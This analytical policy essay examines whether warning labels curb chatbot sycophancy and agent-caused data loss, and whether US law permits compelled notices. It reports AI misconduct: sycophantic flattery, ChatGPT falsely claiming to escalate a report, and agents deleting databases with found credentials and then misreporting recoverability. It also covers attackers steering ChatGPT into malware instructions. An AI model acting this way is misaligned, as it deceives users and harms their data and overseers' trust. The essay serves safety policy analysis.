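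The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Everyone talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, and only the banner above the conversation differed:

- The first group saw no banner.
- The second group saw an AI disclosure: "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The third group saw a sycophancy warning, which stated that the chatbot was AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
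- The fourth group saw the sycophancy warning followed by a sentence stating that such agreement had proved harmful to people's relationships and well-being.

The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. This is discouraging for most of the state companion laws, even though those laws are meant for longer relationships.

Both explicit warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Trust in its integrity fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the shorter warning and 0.16 with the longer one, and trust in its competence fell by 0.11 with each. Participants also rated it less objective (0.11 with each) and were less inclined to use it again (0.15 and 0.11). But they felt just as understood and cared for as people who saw no banner.

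The warning banners did not reliably change what participants thought of their own conduct. In the table, a positive number means that participants who saw a banner felt less in the right, or more willing to make amends, than those who did not.

| Banner | Outcome | Improvement (d) | 95% confidence interval | Rules out 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Sense of being right | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | Borderline |
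| Sycophancy warning | Sense of being right | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | No |
| Warning with effects | Sense of being right | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | No |
| AI disclosure | Willingness to make amends | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | Yes |
| Sycophancy warning | Willingness to make amends | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | No |
| Warning with effects | Willingness to make amends | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | Yes |

The last column applies a rule that the researchers set before collecting data. They would conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if the confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. If the interval lay entirely above zero, they would conclude that the banner had worked. None of the six intervals lies entirely above zero, but only two clearly meet the condition for "no meaningful difference". Three fail it, including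 both results for the shorter warning, so small benefits remain possible. The abstract's wording, that the warnings do "not reliably reduce" sycophancy's influence, is therefore fair, but the paper's later statement that labels "do not reduce" users' susceptibility is too strong.

An improvement of 0.15 would be small but not worthless. In a random pair of one person from the group with a banner and one from the group without, the person with the banner would be less self-righteous about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect. Given the spread of answers in Cheng and colleagues' live chat, 0.15 is about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. Sycophancy had raised people's sense of being right by a full point, so such a banner would undo about a quarter of that increase. It would undo more than half of the drop in willingness to make amends, which was smaller.

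The best estimates of the two warnings' effects on the sense of being right are lower, at 0.08 and 0.09. Detecting an effect of 0.08 with 80% probability would take about 2,450 people in each group, nearly four times as many as the experiment had, but a large chatbot operator could run a trial of that size in an afternoon.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people see the chatbot and how much it influences them. The longer warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and participants' sense of being right by 0.09, which was not. Two effects so close in size are poor evidence of a gap. The researchers' conclusion is still the more likely one, because trust in the chatbot's integrity fell about twice as much, and willingness to make amends hardly changed under the longer warning.

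They offer three explanations for it. Banners appeal to deliberate judgement, but sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, and the banners did not reduce that feeling. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that it is happening to them. Finally, a warning may make people wrongly believe they understand how the chatbot works, which could lead them to rely on it more.

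The experiment has limits besides its size. It covered only one conversation. In another study led by Ibrahim, sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with human interaction over three weeks, and attention to a banner would probably have faded in that time. The participants were not delusional, and they reported what they intended to do, not whether they apologised. Because everyone talked to a sycophantic chatbot, the experiment can't show how much of the harm each banner removed without using numbers from the earlier study.

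The model dated from November 2024, but its age matters less than it might seem. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer model. On one benchmark, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time without special instructions and 54.8% of the time when instructed to put accuracy first. In their own experiment, with 200 people discussing policy questions, the more sycophantic versions did not change participants' opinions significantly more or less often than the others.

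### Warnings that did and did not reduce a chatbot's influence

Other experiments have found that people can remain just as open to influence after reading a label. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces in political discussions. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read messages about public policy. Some were told that an AI model had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages persuaded people with or without the AI label.

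DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a warning did make ChatGPT less persuasive. Their 2,144 American participants each held a misconception about economic policy and discussed it with ChatGPT over three rounds. Some first read the warning, a short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their side.

That warning was about bias against the user, and people readily resist an adviser they believe is against them. A sycophancy banner has to get them to resist one that is on their side. The result should also worry advocates of labels, because ChatGPT was arguing against a false belief and the warning made its argument less effective. A vague banner about unreliable outputs could do the same. A user who has come to distrust vaccines could ignore the banner while the chatbot agrees with her, then use it to discount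 the chatbot's objections. A warning specifically about agreement carries less of this risk, since it gives her no reason to dismiss a reply that contradicts her.

Warnings about particular false claims are more effective. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) reports that warning 4,293 registered voters in advance about specific election rumours reduced their belief in those rumours for at least a week. One message can prepare millions of people for the same rumour about voting machines, but a chatbot banner cannot describe in advance the private theory that one user will develop with the chatbot, or how that user will describe a family quarrel.

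A banner could instead recommend something to do. The three banners in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment named a problem and left users to work out the remedy. One possible remedy comes from Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, in *Ask don't tell*, who found that models are less sycophantic when users phrase their input as a question. A notice might therefore read:

> Chatbots tend to take your side. Before you act on this advice, ask how the other person would describe what happened.

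The second sentence would direct the user to the other person's view, which sycophantic replies tend to leave out, and she could follow the advice in a few seconds. Nobody has tested it. A very sycophantic model might describe that view in a way that makes it easy to dismiss, so the advice would work best with less sycophantic chatbots, whose users need it least.

### Why a label may fail someone with a delusion

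Chandra and colleagues explicitly considered mandatory warnings and used their simulation to estimate the most one could achieve. They made the simulated user fully aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She estimated how sycophantic it was from how often it agreed with her, and discounted what it told her accordingly.

With this knowledge, far fewer simulated users became 99% sure of the false belief at every level of sycophancy. But the share was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above that range, the flattery became so obvious that users stopped trusting the chatbot. The warning therefore worked worst when the chatbot flattered only some of the time, because users still had reason to believe its replies. Among informed users, a sycophantic chatbot limited to true statements misled more people than one that made things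 up, probably because selective truths are harder to spot.

Real users would probably do worse, because the simulated user reasons perfectly and never gets tired, frightened or excited. But real users have one advantage, which is that they can ask someone else, while the simulated user hears about the world only from the chatbot. The New York Times reported that Allan Brooks, a Canadian who became convinced that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery with ChatGPT, began to give up the belief after he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

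Chandra and colleagues point out that Torres and Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of flattering them, yet both kept spiralling. A hazard warning would have told them what they had already worked out. Their cases show that suspicion alone is not always enough to stop a spiral. But two cases don't prove that warnings are useless, because people who became suspicious and stopped in time would not have made the news.

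A person can also fit the label into a delusion. A man who believes that his chatbot has become conscious and that its makers are hiding this will expect them to display a banner denying it. Seeing the banner therefore does not weaken his belief and may strengthen it.

The chatbot's replies can also undermine the label. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports test conversations in which GPT-4o's replies included claims to be conscious and the plea "stay with me". If an AI disclosure appeared above such a conversation, the user could still ask the chatbot whether the disclosure was true, and a warm, fluent answer might persuade her more than a fixed line of text.

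A chatbot's answer to a question about a safety notice may well be false. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), by a former OpenAI researcher, analyses more than a million words of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT said it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Brooks asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT assured him that it was, although it had no such ability. A chatbot can similarly invent a reason why a safety notice doesn't apply. An operator could reduce this risk by writing a fixed answer for any question about the notice, although a user in a long conversation might ask indirectly.

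Apparently no one has published an experiment on how people with delusions respond to a warning label, or on how chatbots explain one when users ask. Researchers could easily test the chatbots by adding a label to simulated conversations with a deluded user and grading the replies. Testing people with delusions would be much harder to do ethically.

### Telling users afterwards

The after-the-fact notice the attorneys general requested could avoid some of the banner's weaknesses. It would concern replies the user remembers, so she could not easily assume the problem affects only other people. If it arrived by email, she would read it outside the chat, where the chatbot could not explain it away. Operators would not have to send it to everyone, which would prevent most of the habituation.

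A warning label would also reach users who had not noticed a chatbot's sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which users were unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happened.

It is uncertain whether the notice would change people's minds. After their experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues told every participant that the researchers had assigned the chatbot its flattering stance and that its approval was not a real judgement, which is almost exactly what the attorneys general want companies to tell users. But the researchers had already taken their measurements, so nobody knows whether participants then felt less in the right. Asking the same questions again after the explanation would have provided the first evidence.

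Older research suggests that some of the effect would remain. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave students invented scores on a test of judgement, then revealed that the scores were false. Students given high scores still rated their ability more highly than those given low ones. The correction worked better when the researchers also explained how a first impression can persist after the evidence for it is discredited. A notice modelled on this would tell the user that certain replies were unreliable, that she may still feel sure they were correct, and that this feeling is not evidence.

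Notices about reinforcing false beliefs would be impractical in conversations about ordinary quarrels, because chatbots side with users in about half of the cases where other people would not. They make more sense for delusions, which are rarer and more dangerous, if the company can identify the harmful replies.

Brooks's case suggests that software can detect at least the extreme cases of a chatbot reinforcing false beliefs. Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI saw such flags while Brooks was chatting, but an automatic notice after the first few days might have reached him weeks before he worked out the truth.

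Milder cases are harder to judge. One grader in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* noted that a GPT-5 reply had redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. Another first thought ChatGPT was feeding a delusion, then decided on a closer reading that its elaborate language only repeated the same content. Software that judges these transcripts will also make mistakes, since even human graders can change their minds about them.

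Because delusions are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can send most of its notices to the wrong people. Suppose that 0.07% of a million users are in a delusional episode, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 of the 700 people in an episode and about 10,000 who are not, so only about 6% of the notices would go to the right people. The rest might go to novelists, people with unusual religious beliefs, or physicists with an odd theory, and some of them would be offended that a company had classed their ideas as possible delusions.

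The people whom the detector correctly flags could react worse. A man who already thinks that someone is watching him would take an email from a technology company about his private conversations as confirmation. The company could lessen this danger by describing a fault in the product without judging the user. It might tell him that ChatGPT gave him unreliable answers on certain dates, list the answers, and suggest that he go through them with someone he trusts. It could try this first with people whose conversations have already calmed down, who are more likely to read the message as a correction than as part of a plot against them.

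## Notices about running commands that an AI has written

A notice about a command has to appear before the computer runs it, because a notice that arrives after a destructive command has deleted files may be useless. A late notice can still help when a chatbot has misled someone in conversation. If it misled a man about his sister, for example, the company can tell him a week later and he can still apologise to her.

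### What one line can do

People usually enter commands in a terminal, a window that takes typed text instead of clicks. The computer runs each line exactly as typed, as soon as the user presses Enter. A user can recover a folder dragged to the bin, but the equivalent command usually erases the folder immediately. A single line can also download a program from the internet and start it without showing the user an installer or the name of the program's author.

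A small mistake in a command can delete far more than intended. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". On many computers that character also stands for the user's home folder, where documents and photos are kept, and the agent deleted that folder instead. In another case, badly formed quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive. Few people without programming experience would have spotted either mistake.

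Users can run an AI's command in two ways. They may copy it from a chat and paste it into a terminal. They can read it first, though they may not understand it, and the chatbot's operator can't see what is on their computer. Or they may give an agent a task and let it choose the commands, sometimes hundreds in a session. The agent's software can inspect each command and the files around it before the command runs, but users who have turned off permission prompts won't see notices that depend on those prompts.

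### Commands copied from a chat

The security company Kaspersky (2025) described a campaign that relied on people's trust in ChatGPT's website. The attackers bought search adverts that led Mac users to a page on the site that looked like a software installation guide. The page was a shared conversation that the attackers had steered ChatGPT into producing and then trimmed, and its genuine web address made it look official. Anyone who followed the instructions ran a command that installed data-stealing software and a hidden way back into the computer. An accuracy notice would have done little to protect these readers, because they needed to know that a stranger had arranged the conversation.

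A chatbot can also endanger users when no attacker is involved in the conversation. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made code that anyone can publish in public collections, and chatbots sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices this can publish hostile code under the invented name, and the next person who follows the same advice will install it. In a study presented at a security conference in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had sixteen models write 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by openly available models did not exist. Those models are now old, and current ones probably invent fewer names.

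A label such as "AI-written commands may be harmful" doesn't help users spot a package whose name the AI made up, because the command to install it looks just like a safe one. Software could look up the name and report that nobody has published such a package, or that someone first published it three days ago.

### Agents that deleted data

According to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025), a Replit agent erased records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies in July 2025. The agent then wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He recovered it himself, so the incident ended better than the first reports suggested, but a user who believed the agent might have given up.

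In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed the database and its backups with one request and caused a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives the hosting company Railway's version, explains that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem, found an access key stored on the user's machine, and used it to send the deletion request. Railway later recovered all the data, and the backups had only appeared to be missing.

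Railway already gave people who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to undo it. The agent used an interface meant for software, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the same delay there. A warning on the website would not have helped either, because the agent never visited the pages that would have shown it.

People outside the software business can be hurt too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a production that reportedly lost a finished season. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion that averaged about 466 files a second, so a user who noticed the mistake after ten seconds would already have lost thousands.

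Zhong and colleagues conducted the broadest study, covering 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated a way to attack. Agents overwrote files in 44% of those 207 reports, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets such as passwords in the rest. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40% involved a permanent loss of some or all of it. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

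These figures can't be used to calculate the risk per user, and they probably over-represent permanent losses, because people seldom post about files they quickly restored.

The hazard is real, but the first premise of the argument for a mandate also requires that users underestimate it, and many don't, at least in general. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights, which allow changes to the whole computer. These people already know that deletion is dangerous, but they have difficulty recognising the one dangerous command among hundreds of ordinary ones. Newcomers who build software through an agent without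 reading the code may know less, but the survey did not cover them.

### How people respond to technical warnings

Browser warnings are the best-studied technical notices that interrupt people before they act. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. People clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. They clicked past warnings about insecure connections more often, 33% of the time in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

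Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning, with simpler text and a prominent button for the safe choice. Felt and colleagues reported in 2015 that nearly 30% more of all users then turned back, although the team failed in its aim of making people understand the threat. A well-designed warning can therefore steer people who don't understand it. But turning back from a website is easy, and there is usually another one to use, whereas someone who refuses to run a command still has a broken program to fix.

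Laboratory work suggests that attention to repeated warnings fades very quickly. In a 2015 study, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning. Warnings that changed in appearance held attention better. In 2018, several of the same researchers published a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings varied in appearance.

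Coding agents repeat their prompts far more often than browsers do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted before starting work. A plan is written in ordinary language, appears less often and describes a whole piece of work, any of which could explain the difference. People may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature.

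Even a perfectly careful user can have a high approval rate. If one command in 2,000 were dangerous, a user who refused only that one would approve 99.95%. Anthropic ran a better test of carelessness, which measured whether people refuse a clearly dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated filter blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

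The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, because it published the study to justify replacing most prompts with the filter. Human review would still have to be several times better in real use than in the study to match the filter.

Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. Low stakes can't easily explain that decline, since the stakes didn't change. But part of the decline may reflect who was still being tested by then, because testers who clicked through without reading would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner.

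Software practitioners rate their own attention more highly. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained about having to click something "every 10 seconds". In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on programming tasks, and they were often highly confident even when they had missed defects that produced no visible error.

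Plainer wording may help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people who did not work in software. In a simulated day, an agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The prompts described each action in everyday language. Among the 34 people who had to approve every action, the average participant blocked 59.6% of the unwanted actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. The share of unwanted actions blocked rises to about two-thirds if a harmless phone call to an airport, which nearly everyone approved, is excluded.

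That is far better than 13.6%, but the two studies differ in more than wording. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unwanted, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, and a typical session took only about eleven minutes. Even so, a third of participants approved permanently deleting the timesheet. Plain language looks promising, but the comparison doesn't show how much it would help after a month of daily use.

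### Notices that interrupt pasting

Some software already interrupts people when they paste a command or code. Chrome has a console where developers can run code on the page they are viewing. Scammers persuade people to paste code there that hands over their accounts, a trick known as self-XSS. Google's *How Chrome DevTools helps to defend against self-XSS attacks* explains that Chrome blocks an inexperienced user's first paste and shows a warning to paste only code that they understand and have reviewed. The user has to type "allow pasting" to continue, and Chrome doesn't show the warning again after that.

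Typing "allow pasting" takes a few seconds and, unlike clicking "OK", can't be done by reflex. Users do it only once, so they have little chance to get used to it. However, Google gives no figures on how many people the warning has protected, and a scammer can add "type *allow pasting*" to the instructions. Chrome also never shows the warning to anyone who has run five lines in the console, which is a low bar for experience.

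Apple added a similar alert to the Mac's Terminal in March 2026. According to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026), the alert is headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked" and says that scammers often encourage people to paste text into Terminal. It lists "chat agents" among the places where such instructions appear. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* adds that only people who don't regularly use Terminal see the alert, and that they can choose "Paste Anyway". If the Mac recognises known malware, it blocks the command and shows a different alert. Apple's *Terminal and script protections* presents the alert as a response to attackers who have turned to persuading people because better defences stop their software.

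This is the closest existing notice to a hazard warning about commands from a chatbot, and no chatbot law required it. It would have appeared at the right moment for inexperienced victims of the campaign that Kaspersky described. But it warns about scammers, and most bad commands from a chatbot are probably mistakes. A student who asks a chatbot how to free up disk space would see "possible malware" whether the suggested command is harmless or would erase her coursework. If the first few commands turn out fine, she will learn to click "Paste Anyway". The alert also appears to offer no protection against agents, which run commands without pasting them.

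### Counting the false alarms

A hypothetical example shows how much the timing of a notice matters. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands a week for one user, and one command in 2,000 is destructive. The user will encounter a destructive command about once every ten weeks, or five times a year.

If the law requires a notice on every command, she sees 2,000 notices for each real danger. Now suppose that a filter flags 2% of commands, including 90% of the destructive ones, and that a notice appears only on those. Out of 2,000 commands it flags 40, and it has a 90% chance of catching the one that matters:

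2,000 × 0.02 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 44 notices for each danger caught

| Rule | Notices a week | Share of dangers flagged | Notices per danger flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on every command | 200 | 100% | 2,000 |
| Invented filter | 4 | 90% | 44 |
| Filter with Anthropic's published error rates | About 1 | 83% | 11 |

The last row keeps the same invented user but uses error rates that Anthropic published for an earlier version of its filter. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of dangerous ones. The miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The invented filter is therefore well within what existing technology can do.

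Showing fewer notices protects the user better only if she heeds a larger share of them. If she refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands that carried a notice under either rule, she would stop 13.6% of all dangerous commands with a notice on every command, but only 12.2% with the filter (0.9 × 13.6%), because it misses 10% of them. She would need to heed at least 15% of the filter's notices to avoid being worse off. If she heeded them as often as browser users heed warnings about malicious software, which is at least three-quarters of the time, she would stop about two-thirds of the dangerous commands.

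Nobody knows which figure is closer for agents. In Yan's experiment, a second group saw 10 prompts instead of 18, because a model handled the routine actions. That group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the people who saw every prompt. The session may have been too short for fatigue to matter. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will read a notice just because it is rare.

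### What a legal duty could sensibly require

A general banner would be the easiest requirement to write and the least useful, because it would be as uninformative as California's blanket cancer warnings. It would have told Lemkin little, since he had already instructed the agent to change nothing. Requiring a prompt before every command would be worse than it looks, because the prompts would replace automated filters that seem to catch more harmful commands than people do. Anthropic made its filter the default for most of its coding customers in August 2026, and a badly drafted law could force the company to bring the old prompts back.

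A better duty would apply to certain classes of command. Four seem worth covering:

- deleting or overwriting data that the user did not name
- using administrator rights
- installing software from a source that the user did not choose
- sending passwords or private data to another computer

Most of these notices match limits that practitioners already set for themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra permissions more carefully than other requests.

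The law should define the classes by a command's effect, not its wording. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter had judged the text of a command instead of what it would do. There are many ways to delete a file, so a filter that blocks only the usual one lets the others through. A short, ordinary-looking command can also run a script that could contain anything.

Once a command falls into one of these classes, the notice should tell the user what it will do. Ordinary prompts often fail at this. Zhong and colleagues link 31 of their 290 reports to approval requests that showed the command without making its effects clear. In the PocketOS case, the request identified the storage only by a code, so even an attentive reader might not have recognised it as the live database. A useful notice might read:

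> This will permanently delete 4,212 files in your Photos folder. You did not mention this folder. You cannot undo this.

The user can check each sentence against what she wanted. The number and the folder show the scale of the action. From the second sentence she learns that the action goes beyond her request, and from the third that she can't fix a mistake later. Someone who has never used a terminal could make a sensible decision from this notice.

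Such a statement is harder to produce reliably than to require. If the agent writes the description itself, it may repeat the mistake that made the command dangerous. An agent that mistakes "~" for an unwanted file will describe the command as deleting an unwanted file. The description should come from separate software that inspects the files concerned. Zhong and colleagues built a system that goes further. It runs the command while holding back its changes, then lists the files that the command would modify or delete, so the user approves its real effects. Leaks can't be handled this way, because a password can't be taken back once the agent has sent it, so the system blocks access to sensitive files until the user agrees. Software like this also lets users reverse mistakes, as backups do, which may be more useful than the notice.

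The duty would have to be more modest for commands that people copy from a chat. The operator doesn't know what is in the user's folders, but its software can detect that a command deletes files or runs a program from the internet. The operator could state this next to the button that copies the command. OpenAI could have put such a notice on the shared conversation that Kaspersky described, stating that the command would download and run a program from a site unconnected with OpenAI. The attackers could have moved the instructions elsewhere, but the instructions would then have lost the official web address that made them believable.

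### Would professionals switch it off?

Many developers would turn these notices off if they could, and some already do. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent began in a mode that skips permission checks. Zhong and colleagues connect 80 of their 290 reports to actions that users had set the agent to approve automatically, which some call "YOLO mode". Even a single step can irritate people who face it often. In *Is it possible to disable paste protection "allow pasting" when using web-ext?* (Juraj M., 2024), a developer whose tool opened a fresh copy of Chrome every time asked how to get rid of the phrase. In *Revisit self-XSS protection*, a request on Mozilla's bug tracker, nchevobbe wanted to reconsider Firefox's version to avoid annoying "genuine users", but Mozilla closed the request without making the change.

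The objection is convincing against a notice on every command. A professional who sees 200 notices a week can reasonably switch them off, and a law that forbade this would mostly make people click through them faster. The objection is much weaker against one to four notices a week that each describe a serious and irreversible action. These take a developer perhaps a minute a week, which is less time than restoring one deleted folder.

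Google and Apple avoid much of the problem by exempting experienced users, and a law could do the same for commands that people paste. Experience is a poor reason for an exemption for agents, because it helps people understand a command but doesn't ensure that they still read each one after seeing hundreds. PocketOS was a software company, and Anthropic's engineers have had agents misread an instruction and delete shared work.

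A law could instead let professionals write their own rules, allowing some classes of command and forbidding others. Yan tested this with people outside the software industry. Participants chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when the system asked. People who set no rules and decided on each action individually approved only 40% of the unwanted ones. The option to set rules did not make Yan's participants safer, though they may not be typical of professionals, who could write firmer rules.

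Who bears the loss also matters. A programmer who turns off the notice on her own laptop mostly risks her own work, but the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS had not chosen the agent or its settings. A sensible rule might let individuals switch off notices for their own files but keep them for databases that hold other people's data, if the agent's software can distinguish between them.

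## Whether a government may compel the notice

A court can strike down a law that orders a company to display a notice, even if the notice would help users. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that schools could not force pupils to salute the flag, and in 1977 that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto on his number plate. Companies have this protection too, but governments have more power to compel their speech when they advertise and sell things. Courts apply one of three tests to a compelled notice, and the choice of test often decides the case.

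### The three tests

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure because stating a fact about his own services does an advertiser little harm. Under this test, a government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it offers, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Ohio's aim was to prevent deception, but several appeals courts have since accepted other aims, such as public health. Chatbot warnings depend on that extension because most are meant to prevent harm rather than correct a misleading advert.

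Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to rules on commercial speech (mainly advertising) that don't qualify for the lenient test. The government must show that it has a substantial interest, that the rule directly advances it, and that the rule doesn't go much further than necessary. A state would therefore need evidence that its notice works, and there is little such evidence for chatbots.

Courts apply strict scrutiny to most other compelled speech. Few laws pass this test, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to pursue it by the narrowest effective means.

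The Supreme Court showed the limits of the lenient *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned two notices that California required at clinics, most of them opposed to abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to this notice because it described the state's services instead of the clinic's own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

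The second notice is closer to an AI disclosure. Unlicensed centres had to state that California had not licensed them as medical facilities, a fact nobody disputed. California lost even assuming the lenient test applied, because it had no real evidence that women mistook these centres for licensed ones and because the notice was too intrusive. A centre with a billboard reading "Choose Life" might have had to surround that message with a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. Even a factual notice must therefore address a real problem and take up a reasonable amount of space.

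The Court added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible". That protects familiar warnings, such as those on medicines, but a warning about sycophancy has no such history.

### Warnings on other products

Several appeals courts have applied these tests to warnings that resemble the ones proposed for chatbots.

| Warning | What it stated or showed | Result |
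|---|---|---|
| First set of US cigarette pictures | Photographs and drawings of smoking's harms, with a stop-smoking hotline | Struck down in 2012 |
| Second set of US cigarette pictures | Statements such as "Smoking causes head and neck cancer", with realistic pictures | Upheld on free-speech grounds in 2024 |
| San Francisco soda adverts | Drinks with added sugar contribute to obesity, diabetes and tooth decay | Blocked in 2019 |
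| Berkeley phone shops | Carrying a phone in a pocket may exceed federal limits on radio-wave exposure | Upheld on free-speech grounds in 2019 |
| California's glyphosate warning | The weedkiller glyphosate is linked to cancer | Struck down in 2023 |
| Texas pornography sites | Pornography is "potentially biologically addictive" and harms the brain | Blocked in 2024 |

In the first cigarette case, a federal appeals court in Washington held that the pictures were meant to provoke emotion and push people to quit, so they were not purely factual. It applied intermediate scrutiny, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lost because it had no good evidence that the pictures would reduce smoking. Another appeals court later upheld the second set under the lenient test, reasoning that a picture can be disturbing and still show a real consequence of smoking. A trial judge then put those warnings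 on hold because the FDA had issued eleven when Congress had specified nine.

Those two rulings support different conclusions, and the first poses a problem for anyone who wants an effective warning. Brewer and colleagues found that pictures on cigarette packs led more smokers to try to quit because the pictures upset them. The Washington court objected to that emotional effect.

San Francisco's soda warning failed in court because of its size. It had to fill 20% of each advert, and the city's own evidence suggested that a warning half as large would have been enough. The court didn't need to decide whether the statement was factual. The larger version of California's social media label, which covers most of the screen, could face a similar challenge.

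The glyphosate case matters most for chatbots because it concerned a scientific dispute. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and most other regulators disagreed. California offered to let companies use a longer warning that reported both views. Two of the three judges still held that the warning was not purely factual and uncontroversial, and that it also failed intermediate scrutiny. Under that ruling, a state can't compel a disputed message just because it accurately attributes the message to the experts who hold that view. This makes California's social media label harder to defend, since the label attributes its claims to the Surgeon General.

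Texas went much further than California and presented contested claims about brain damage as established fact. The appeals court that blocked its warnings called them too contentious and controversial for the lenient test. Slashdot's *NY Orders Apps To Lie About Social Media Addiction*, which reposts a Techdirt opinion piece, treats that ruling as a sign that New York's social media label will fail too. The comparison is reasonable but not conclusive, since New York could word its label more carefully. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for the same sites in 2025, but that appeal did not cover the health warnings.

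In 2024 a federal judge in California blocked most of a law on deceptive election videos that required a label even on parodies made with AI. The label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, and it would have filled the entire screen in the parody before the court. The ruling suggests that requiring a label such as "AI made this" can be unlawful, even when the label is true, if it obscures what the speaker wanted to express. The judge's objection would not apply to a line of small print under a chat window.

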